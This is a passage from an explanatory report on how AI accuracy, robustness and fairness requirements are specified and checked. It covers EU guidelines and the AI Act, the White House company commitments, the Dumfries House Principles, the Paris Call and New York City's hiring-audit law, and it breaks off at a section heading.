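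The later texts are more detailed and the AI Act is binding, but none of the three published so far specifies how accurate a system must be. Each later text describes that decision more fully but still leaves it to someone else. A developer of software to spot skin cancer in photographs of moles could read all three without learning what share of cancers it may miss.

### Drafting and piloting the guidelines

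The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its members included ethicists, lawyers, machine-learning researchers and trade unionists. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version in April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

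The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about how a system works and why it reached a decision. Seven requirements follow from these. The second, "technical robustness and safety", rests mainly on the prevention of harm. The group wrote that a high level of accuracy is "especially crucial in situations where the AI system directly affects human lives". A skin-cancer detector does affect lives directly, so it should be highly accurate, but whoever builds or uses it decides what counts as "high".

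The guidelines ended with a trial version of the checklist. One of its questions was whether the organisation had assessed what "level and definition of accuracy" its system needed. This prompted the organisation to choose an answer but did not supply one.

The Commission piloted the checklist from June to December 2019. The pilot included day-long interviews with 50 selected companies, one survey for technical people and another for everyone else, and an online forum for comments, according to *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) by Stix, who coordinated the expert group. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part.

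The pilot, which Stix describes as stress-testing the recommendations in the real world, was closer to trying out a form on the people who will have to fill it in. Participants could tell the group that a question was confusing, irrelevant to their product or missing. That feedback is useful, but it does not show whether two teams would give the same answers about the same system, or whether the checklist made any system more accurate. Companies willing to give up a day for an interview were probably also more interested in AI ethics than most.

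Stix summarises other criticisms: that industry had too much influence and ethicists too little, that the group had obscured the "red lines" around unacceptable uses of AI, and that nobody would enforce the guidelines. A requirement that lets developers choose their own level of accuracy does suit them, but its vagueness is not in itself evidence of lobbying, because no single level would have made sense for both a cancer detector and a film recommender.

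### A checklist without a pass mark

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in 2020. Three of its five main questions on accuracy are whether low accuracy could have "critical, adversarial or damaging consequences", whether the organisation has "a series of steps to monitor, and document" accuracy, and whether it properly communicates the expected level of accuracy to users.

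The trial question about what level of accuracy the system needed no longer appears. The nearest equivalent is a question in the safety section about whether the organisation has defined "risk metrics and risk levels". A footnote warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives too. A company could still answer every accuracy question satisfactorily with a detector that missed 40% of cancers, as long as it monitored the misses, recorded them and told users about them.

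The questions on fairness are more demanding. Organisations have to say whether they considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether they consulted the communities affected. No similar question covers who should choose between missed cancers and false alarms, although that choice depends just as much on values.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, object that most ALTAI questions need only a yes or no and the list lacks recommendations developers can act on. Some of their criticism comes from an earlier review, and they propose their own alternative. The online version of ALTAI does produce recommendations, but according to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, these and the results are "confidential and available to you only". A patient or a hospital therefore can't look up how a company answered, let alone whether it acted on the advice.

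The expert group hoped ALTAI's questions would encourage "thoughtful reflection" and did not intend them as a test. It let organisations add or leave out questions, and refused to guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the seven requirements. The list seems reasonable as a way to start a discussion, but it becomes misleading if a company presents the completed list as evidence that its product is accurate.

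### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

Few voluntary AI guidelines have affected legislation as much or as clearly as these. Stix reports that the Commission based the legal duties it proposed in 2020 for high-risk AI on the seven requirements. The Commission had set up the group that wrote the guidelines, so it was always likely to use the group's work.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. The article contains no benchmarks or methods for measuring accuracy, but it requires the European Commission to "encourage" their development.

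Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that "accuracy" in the Act differs from its usual meaning in machine learning, the share of all predictions that are correct. The Commission has explained that it means "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" it was designed for. A provider therefore has to choose one or more metrics for that capability, justify them in its technical documentation and decide what score is good enough. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, though some products, including many medical devices, need approval from an outside body.

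### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people use a skin-cancer detector, and 100 of them have melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 90 | 60 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy people sent to a dermatologist | 490 | 460 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 9,410 | 9,440 |
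| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Both models are right 9,500 times, but B misses four times as many cancers as A. Almost anyone would prefer A, which finds 30 more cancers but leads to 30 more needless appointments. However, Article 15 only requires each model to reach an appropriate level, so a provider doesn't have to sell the better one, and the wording doesn't make clear whether B reaches that level.

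That may depend on what B replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other people see a specialist only if their family doctor notices something suspicious. If B replaced dermatologists who found 85 of every 100 melanomas, patients would be worse off. If it offered an extra check to people nobody was examining, even a model that missed 40% of cancers might save lives.

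Overall accuracy is a poor guide because melanoma is rare. A program that labelled everybody healthy would be 99% accurate in this example but would find no cancers.

A third model makes the choice harder. Model C misses only 2 melanomas but sends 1,290 healthy people to a dermatologist, so its accuracy is just 87%. Compared with A, it finds 8 more cancers and causes 800 more needless appointments. Let $U$ be the number of needless appointments that would be as bad as one missed cancer. The total harm from each model is then

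$$\text{A: } 10U + 490 \qquad\qquad \text{C: } 2U + 1290$$

and the two are equal when $8U = 800$, or $U = 100$. Anybody who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 100 needless appointments should prefer C, although it is less accurate. Tests can help estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does, but they can't determine how to weigh one harm against the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number assumes that one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is itself controversial.

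A more sophisticated metric does not avoid the problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick people that a model identifies and the share of healthy people that it clears. There are 99 healthy people for each person with melanoma, so the metric counts one missed cancer as heavily as 99 false alarms. This is why A and C score almost the same, at about 92.5%. If melanoma were twice as common, a missed cancer would count as heavily as 49 false alarms. So a developer who picks balanced accuracy has picked a value for $U$, perhaps without realising it.

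The score also depends on whose moles are in the test photographs. Suppose only 5 of the 100 melanomas are on dark skin, and a model finds 4 of them. Its detection rate for that group is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%. The Act requires representative test data and figures for relevant groups, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it is hard to balance a dataset by sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis at once, so developers have to decide which characteristics matter most.

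The provider still has to set a pass mark. It could require the model to match an average dermatologist or the best one, either overall or in every group of patients. Article 15 allows any of these.

### Robust against what?

Robustness raises similar difficulties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. A provider still has to work out which disruptions to prepare for and how much loss of performance is acceptable.

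*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of medical image analysis. Both used the same broad type of neural network and the same metric to compare performance before and after a disruption. In the kidney cancer study, researchers used six methods of altering images to fool the model. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American ones.

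Each test made sense for its purpose, but neither can replace the other. A model that resists doctored images may still fail on patients from another country, and vice versa. Two providers could both truthfully report that they had tested for robustness when they had tested for different things. Under Article 15, high-risk systems should be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but an inspector can't tell from that wording which test to expect.

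Tamponi and colleagues want general technical standards, with more specific ones for fields such as healthcare, and a shared collection of tests that providers could add to. This would save companies a lot of duplicated effort. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are less hopeful about standards for accuracy. They doubt that even task-specific ones would give explicit guidance on value choices, and conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the Act's many high-risk uses.

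These positions conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can probably agree that tuberculosis software needs testing on patients from more than one country, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. A medical regulator could set a minimum detection rate for one use, such as replacing dermatologists' annual checks, without claiming that the same rate is right for other uses.

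### The unfinished technical standards

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duty it covers.

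The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for concrete, verifiable specifications. Where these could not cover every use, the bodies were to offer at least a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues judge that the planned documents fall short because they are mostly general and deal almost entirely with neural networks.

The main document on accuracy and robustness, provisionally numbered prEN 18229-2, should cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC still listed it as "under drafting". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to deal mainly with procedure, "leaving key techno-normative choices to providers" and ultimately to enforcement agencies. They use "techno-normative" for technical choices that contain value judgements, such as the choice of balanced accuracy. They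 expect this outcome because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. The final text could still be more specific than they expect.

A harmonised standard on another subject, providers' quality management, is already available. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of this standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal in October 2026. It may help a company organise its testing, but the company can't use it to judge whether a model is accurate enough.

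Outsiders also have trouble following who is deciding what. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop these documents (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The lack of transparency matters more if the drafters end up making choices that affect patients or loan applicants.

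The delays have changed the law's timetable. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver their standards by the end of April 2025, and the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The bank with the loan software has to comply eight months before the maker of the skin-cancer detector. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

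The law firm CMS lists late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement. In theory, the law should be clear enough for companies and authorities to apply without technical standards. The postponement suggests that the EU did not want to rely on the law's wording alone, although the missing authorities would have been a problem however precise the wording was.

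### Regulators and paperwork

"Appropriate" is no more precise than the "high level" of accuracy in the 2019 guidelines, but the law will let national market surveillance authorities interpret it and investigate providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance summary from a German research institute. If an authority decided that missing 40% of melanomas was not appropriate, other developers would learn that this error rate was too high, which they could not have learned from completed ALTAI checklists. Kaplow describes how a broad standard gains content later through decisions like this.

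It may take a long time. Authorities can't enforce Article 15 before December 2027, and most providers will assess themselves, so many questionable choices may never reach an official. A decision about melanoma would also be little help with loans. Each country has its own authority, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about model B. The Braithwaites suspected the same of nursing-home inspectors in different Australian states.

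The duties to test and document systems should be easier to enforce. Fraunhofer FOKUS divides the evidence for Article 15 into yes-or-no checks and matters that need judgement in context. The yes-or-no checks include whether the provider has documented its error rates, completed robustness tests and installed an alert for falling performance. Two inspectors would probably agree on these checks, and Model B could pass them all. The matters that need judgement include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's purpose and whether the testing was thorough.

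The documentation is still useful because it can show the trade-off to the people it affects. A hospital that sees only "95% accurate" in the instructions can't tell A from B. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting metrics separately instead of as one combined score. A technical standard could require makers of diagnostic software to give hospitals the rates of missed cases and false alarms, without its drafters having to agree on acceptable rates. The hospital would then have to decide how many missed cancers to accept, but it would know what it was choosing. It is also better placed than the developer to know who would examine its patients without the software.

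## Company pledges: the 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 Dumfries House Principles

While the EU turned much of its voluntary guidance into law, the US government asked AI companies to make promises in their own names. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, but outsiders knew which companies had made it.

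The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored the 16 companies using what they had published by the end of 2024. The companies met 53% of the criteria on average. But the scores depend partly on how the researchers interpreted the commitments and partly on how much each company chose to publish.

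### Eight promises

Some of the commitments were much more specific than others:

| Commitment | Part of what the companies promised | Points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To give "significant attention" to five listed groups of risks | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To "work toward" sharing safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | To limit access "to those whose job function requires it" | 3 | 23% |
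| Reports from outsiders | To reward people who find weaknesses in AI systems | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI content | To develop watermarks or other marks of origin for audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | To "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI research on problems such as climate change | 3 | 35% |

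Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to misuse it, to find its faults. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

The promise about access to weights is close to a rule, because an inspector inside the company could compare the list of people with access against their jobs. The red-teaming commitment specifies the risks to test for but not how much testing is enough. The commitment on social risks rules out almost nothing, since nearly any large company could claim to be "advancing privacy" in some way.

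The companies did not score higher on more specific commitments. They scored lowest on model weight security and considerably higher on the very general promise about social risks, perhaps because a general promise is easier to satisfy.

The commitments also covered only some models. The July version applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded a new model that only matched its rivals. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was the fairly small Phi-4. The July version probably didn't cover Phi-4.

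### From "protecting children" to a point

The researchers first cut each commitment into short excerpts. In one excerpt, companies "commit generally to" protecting children. The researchers turned this into the question of whether a company takes steps to protect children, but that was still too vague to score, so they wrote a criterion. Under this criterion, a company should work with organisations such as Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and design its services to reduce the risk of people using AI for child exploitation. Paying for outside research was not enough to meet it.

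Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose a meaning for "protecting children", which could include both stopping a model from producing abuse material and monitoring how young children use chatbots. Their criterion covers only the first. A company could therefore earn the point even if its chatbot gave a ten-year-old dangerous advice, or miss it despite working hard to make chatbots safe for children.

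The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company did something else that contradicted them. Meta therefore earned the point for working with Thorn and another child-protection organisation, even though its end-to-end encryption stops anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. A stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point without misreading the commitment.

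Eleven of the 16 companies earned the point. Salesforce earned it for its role in a task force on abuse material, and the source cited dates from 2019, four years before the commitments. Salesforce's conduct may well match its promise, but the promise can't have caused conduct that came before it.

Other criteria were much stricter. The companies had also promised to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. To earn that point, a company needed a lasting educational initiative that covered all four, and no company had one. Both promises were vague, and their criteria differed so much in strictness that the difference between 11 companies and none is weak evidence of whether AI companies care more about children than about public education.

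Even fairly precise wording was hard to score. The companies promised to set up rewards for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders who report security flaws. The rubric gives one point for each alternative, so Adobe got half marks for adding its AI image generator to an existing program, although that seems to be exactly what it promised. If either alternative had been enough for full marks, eight companies would have scored 100% on this commitment and the average would have risen from 34% to 50%.

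### How far the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each criterion, 480 pairs in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the figure includes agreement by chance. In the final scores, companies earned about 53% of the points. If both scorers had initially awarded points at about that rate, they would have agreed half the time by chance, so

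$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.756 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.51$$

The Australian nursing-home inspectors reached an agreement score of at least 0.77 on whether a home was "homelike". They were trained and could walk around the building, whereas the people scoring AI companies had only documents, some much more detailed than others.

The comparison is a little unfair because the team was still refining the rubric's criteria as disagreements came up. New scorers using the finished rubric would presumably agree more often. The 75.6% figure is better evidence about the commitments themselves, and the researchers identify ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement.

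On average, the two scorers disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 points. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic, so the order at the top could easily have been different. The ranking also depends on how much each commitment counts. Public reporting is worth seven points and rewards for outsiders only two, because the text on reporting divides into more parts. Giving every commitment equal weight, rather than every point, puts Microsoft ahead of Google.

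### High scores, low scores and silence

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%), though Apple had joined less than six months before the cut-off date. Apple earned two of its points for things every company did: describing what its model can do and joining a consortium run by a US government institute. Companies would probably have described what their models can do without any promise to the White House, because they have a commercial reason to advertise it.

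The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The gap is partly a result of the scoring, because Amazon, for example, earned two points for information sharing simply by being a member. But the gap is about ten of these points, so membership directly explains only a small part of it.

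Model weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, whether one uses the 17% the study gives in one place or the 22.9% it gives in another. The difference between the two figures is exactly what would result from scoring Palantir at zero in one calculation and at full marks in the other.

This low score is also the hardest to interpret. The researchers gave a company a point only if they found public evidence for it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored zero. Keeping quiet might even be sensible, since a detailed account of the defences could help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company earned each point, so some disclosure must be possible.

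Suppose 60% of companies restrict access to their weights and half of those publish the fact. The average score would be 30%, the same as if only 30% restricted access and all of them published it. A government worried about theft would want to know which was true, but couldn't tell from the score.

For example, the researchers found that Adobe did conduct internal red-teaming of its image generator, but they gave it no point because it was unclear which of the listed risks, if any, the tests covered.

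By contrast, a company could earn full marks for a commitment that did not apply to it. Scale AI received all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images because its flagship product does not generate either. Without those points, its score would have fallen from 11 out of 30 (37%) to seven out of 26 (27%). Among the eight companies that did make models that generate audio or images, the average score for labelling was about 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

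A company may also have behaved worse than its score suggests, because the evidence came from the companies' own documents and the researchers could not check them against what happened inside the companies. The method is still better than asking executives to rate themselves, as in the Australian survey, because anyone can look up the quoted passage and dispute the score.

The companies argued in their own favour. Meta, for example, claimed it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they thought the commitment meant sharing something beyond what was already public.

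### What became of the commitments

The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had undone the companies' commitments. The commitments had no expiry date and nobody was monitoring them, so a company could stop following one without any announcement.

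Journalists did some of the monitoring. A year after the first announcement, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Anthropic published a page listing what it had done under each commitment, which makes its interpretation of them easier to dispute.

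Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had kept them, fit the kind of company making them, and require regular public reports. The White House partly tailored its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent to the companies involved, giving Meta and Microsoft different tasks because the two run different platforms.

### The Dumfries House Principles

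King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then worked out the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

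There are ten principles. The first three are that AI is essential to human progress, that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and that AI must serve people and the environment. Power should be accountable, humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and the principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The last two are that AI can and should create fulfilling work, and improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

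The first principle is an opinion about AI, so nobody can comply with it. The others suggest some kind of conduct, and each principle comes with "practical implications" that add detail, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting.

It is less clear whom the principles commit. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in Ghana's New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them, and Thesis9 writes that AI companies have put their names to them. However, Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that there is no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation describes people from the companies as contributors, and quotes OpenAI's George Osborne saying "we welcome" the principles. Welcoming the principles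 is weaker than promising to follow them, and most contributors may not even have welcomed them publicly.

### Prudence at the frontier

It is hard to disagree that "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", where the frontier means the most capable AI models. But that headline doesn't specify what a developer should do differently.

One way to test the pledge would be to ask each company to publish, before it trains a more capable model, the test result that would make it hold that model back. Suppose a company announces in January that it won't release a model that can complete more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If its new model completes 25% in June and the company releases it in July, any two inspectors would agree that the company had broken its commitment.

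But the company chose the limit. If it had chosen 90%, it could have released the same model and passed. The test is useful for checking whether a company sticks to its own plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan was prudent. It also doesn't stop a company from picking easy hacking tasks for its rivals and hard ones for itself, unless somebody else chooses the tasks.

Counting how often companies delay a release would be simpler but worse, because a company that delays two models might be unusually careful, or it might have trained them so carelessly that both turned out dangerous.

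### Fair sharing of benefits and burdens

The principle on fair sharing has the opposite difficulty, because there is plenty to measure but no agreement on which results would be fair. The principles document mentions the local backlash against data centres. In a hypothetical case, a data centre near a town of 10,000 households uses so much power that it adds £40 a year to each household's electricity bill, or £400,000 in total. Its owner pays the council £1 million a year, which the council uses to cut property tax for the 6,000 households that own their homes.

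The town as a whole gains £600,000 a year. Each household that owns its home gains about £127, while each of the 4,000 that rent loses £40. If the data centre makes a £50 million profit, the town's gain equals 1.2% of it.

A councillor, a tenant and a campaigner could all accept the figures and the principle but disagree about whether this is fair. The councillor could call it fair because the town comes out ahead. The tenant could reply that the people who pay are not the people who benefit, and the campaigner might think 1.2% is insultingly small.

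A usable criterion would be that no group of local households ends up worse off. This data centre would fail, and the council could fix the problem by dividing the money equally. But the criterion leaves out people elsewhere, such as workers who lose their jobs to the AI system the data centre runs. It is also based on the tenant's idea of fairness and offers the campaigner no reason to accept it.

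### Appeal to a human

The third test is the easiest to write. Under the accountability principle, people facing the "most consequential decisions", including those in health, justice, education and security, should be able to appeal to a human being if AI played a part. An inspector could submit an appeal and check whether a person with the power to change the decision replies within, say, 30 days.

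People would still argue about which decisions are "most consequential". A prison sentence must count, but a place at a particular school might not. The phrase "significantly impacts" in Australia's contestability principle raises the same difficulty. A regulator or an industry body could reduce the disagreement by publishing a list of the decisions that count.

An appeals channel can also handle every appeal it receives and still be useless. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide on 1,000 requests for a treatment and refuses them all on medical grounds. Fifty patients appeal, and human reviewers reverse one refusal. The AI system may have been nearly always right, or the reviewers may have just accepted its decisions. To find out, the hospital could give the 50 files to other doctors without showing them the system's decisions. If those doctors would have approved ten of the treatments, the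 appeals were not working properly. This check would still miss mistaken refusals among the 950 patients who didn't appeal, some of whom may not have known that AI was involved.

This principle is the most testable of the three, but it would mostly bind hospitals, courts, schools and police forces. The companies named as contributors build AI systems and seldom make these decisions themselves. If a hospital refused to hear an appeal and a campaigner quoted the principle to OpenAI, the company could reasonably answer that the hospital was responsible. A version aimed at developers might require them to design systems that let a reviewer see the evidence and overrule the result.

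### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is clearer about who promised what. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Nvidia or Amazon.

Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that considers outside testing inappropriate for its next model can refuse it and still claim to have kept its promise.

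The wording on outside experts has become weaker since 2023. Under the White House commitments, companies were to draw on independent experts when red-teaming "all major public releases of new models within scope". That scope was narrow, but within it the companies had not reserved the right to decide whether outside experts were appropriate.

Another passage in the Paris Call is stricter. It commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, together with independent third-party evaluation. Readers have to work out how this fits with the qualified promise about evaluators. The commitment to strict compliance also requires nothing of a company in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any such standards.

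Developers also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is much easier to test, because an inspector could ask for a demonstration. A demonstration would not show whether the company would use the mechanism when a shutdown was expensive. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

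### A yardstick or a substitute for rules?

Thesis9 makes the best case for texts like the Dumfries House Principles. Once a company has publicly welcomed a principle, campaigners, journalists and politicians can quote it when the company acts against it. If the company later removed every way to appeal to a human, for example, the contradiction would be easy to show. The Ditchley Foundation similarly presents the principles as values and limits for judging choices, not as a system of regulation.

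The scoring of the White House commitments shows that outsiders can use a pledge in this way, but it took a lot of work. The researchers had to make 480 judgements and defend each one. The exercise also doesn't show whether such scores change what companies do. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index, which rates technology companies on users' rights, that found it gave social movements useful and newsworthy information. This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that scores help campaigners than that they change how companies behave.

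Critics worry that pledges take the place of enforceable rules. A company gets credit for being responsible when it makes the promise, and a government can point to the promise when asked why it has not legislated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

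It is hard to establish that a pledge has prevented a law, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without it. The history is mixed. The EU's voluntary guidelines led to binding duties, and the White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation arrived. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the reception for the Dumfries House Principles while separately seeking international "guardrails" on AI. But companies have signed many similar pledges, and the US has not passed a law that covers the same commitments.

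Both views may be right about different parts of the same text. A company that promises people an appeal to a human takes a risk, because campaigners can check whether it keeps the promise. Praising prudence carries almost no risk, because hardly any conduct would clearly contradict it, yet it may earn the company as much public credit. The critics' fears are therefore most likely to come true when a pledge is vague.

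Even a precise pledge gives outsiders no power to demand evidence. A company can promise to restrict access to its model weights and then decline to say who has access. A regulator could require the company to share the access list in confidence, which would also address the concern that publishing it could help thieves.

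## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: a specific, binding rule that is also hard to check

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain software to screen applicants have had to get an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. If they don't, they risk a fine for every day they use the software. A company that makes a voluntary pledge, by contrast, can refuse to show outsiders any evidence. But the law is still hard to check. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked up 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell whether any of the other 373 employers had broken the law.

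New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. Much of the law is specific enough for an outsider to check. The latest audit must be less than a year old, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software's seller, and applicants who live in the city must get ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer nearly $550,000.

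### A number without a pass mark

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If the software puts forward 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that don't show up in the broader groups. In one of the city's own examples, with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American and Alaska Native women is 0.79. Only 17 women are in that group, and 7 of them were successful. One more success would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios based on so few people are unstable, auditors may leave out the ratio for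 any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they still publish the group's size and selection rate.

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't mention this rule or set a minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, including the city's own, which a different agency enforces.

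### What the ratio leaves out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits that employers and software companies had published by early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official definition because it compares each group with the most selected one. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

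Suppose the example above also included ten applicants who didn't identify as either men or women, and the software selected six of them. An auditor who included this group would divide women's 30% selection rate by the group's 60% and report a ratio of 0.5 for women. An auditor who excluded the group as too small to compare would still report 0.6. Even a one-line formula leaves some room for interpretation, though much less than the word "fair" would.

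Missing data matter more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer the missing answers. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9, well above 0.8, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under assumptions this extreme, and 28% could be if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else.

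The formula for tools that give scores can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. The auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, but an employer may interview far fewer than half of them. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men and 2 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

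The law also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get excellent ratios. An employer may rely on an audit based mostly on data from other companies' applicants. JetBlue and Pfizer were among several companies that seem to have posted results from the same analysis.

If there are too few real applicants for a meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Some auditors generated scores at random. In a large sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's regulations let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

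### Who decides whether the law applies

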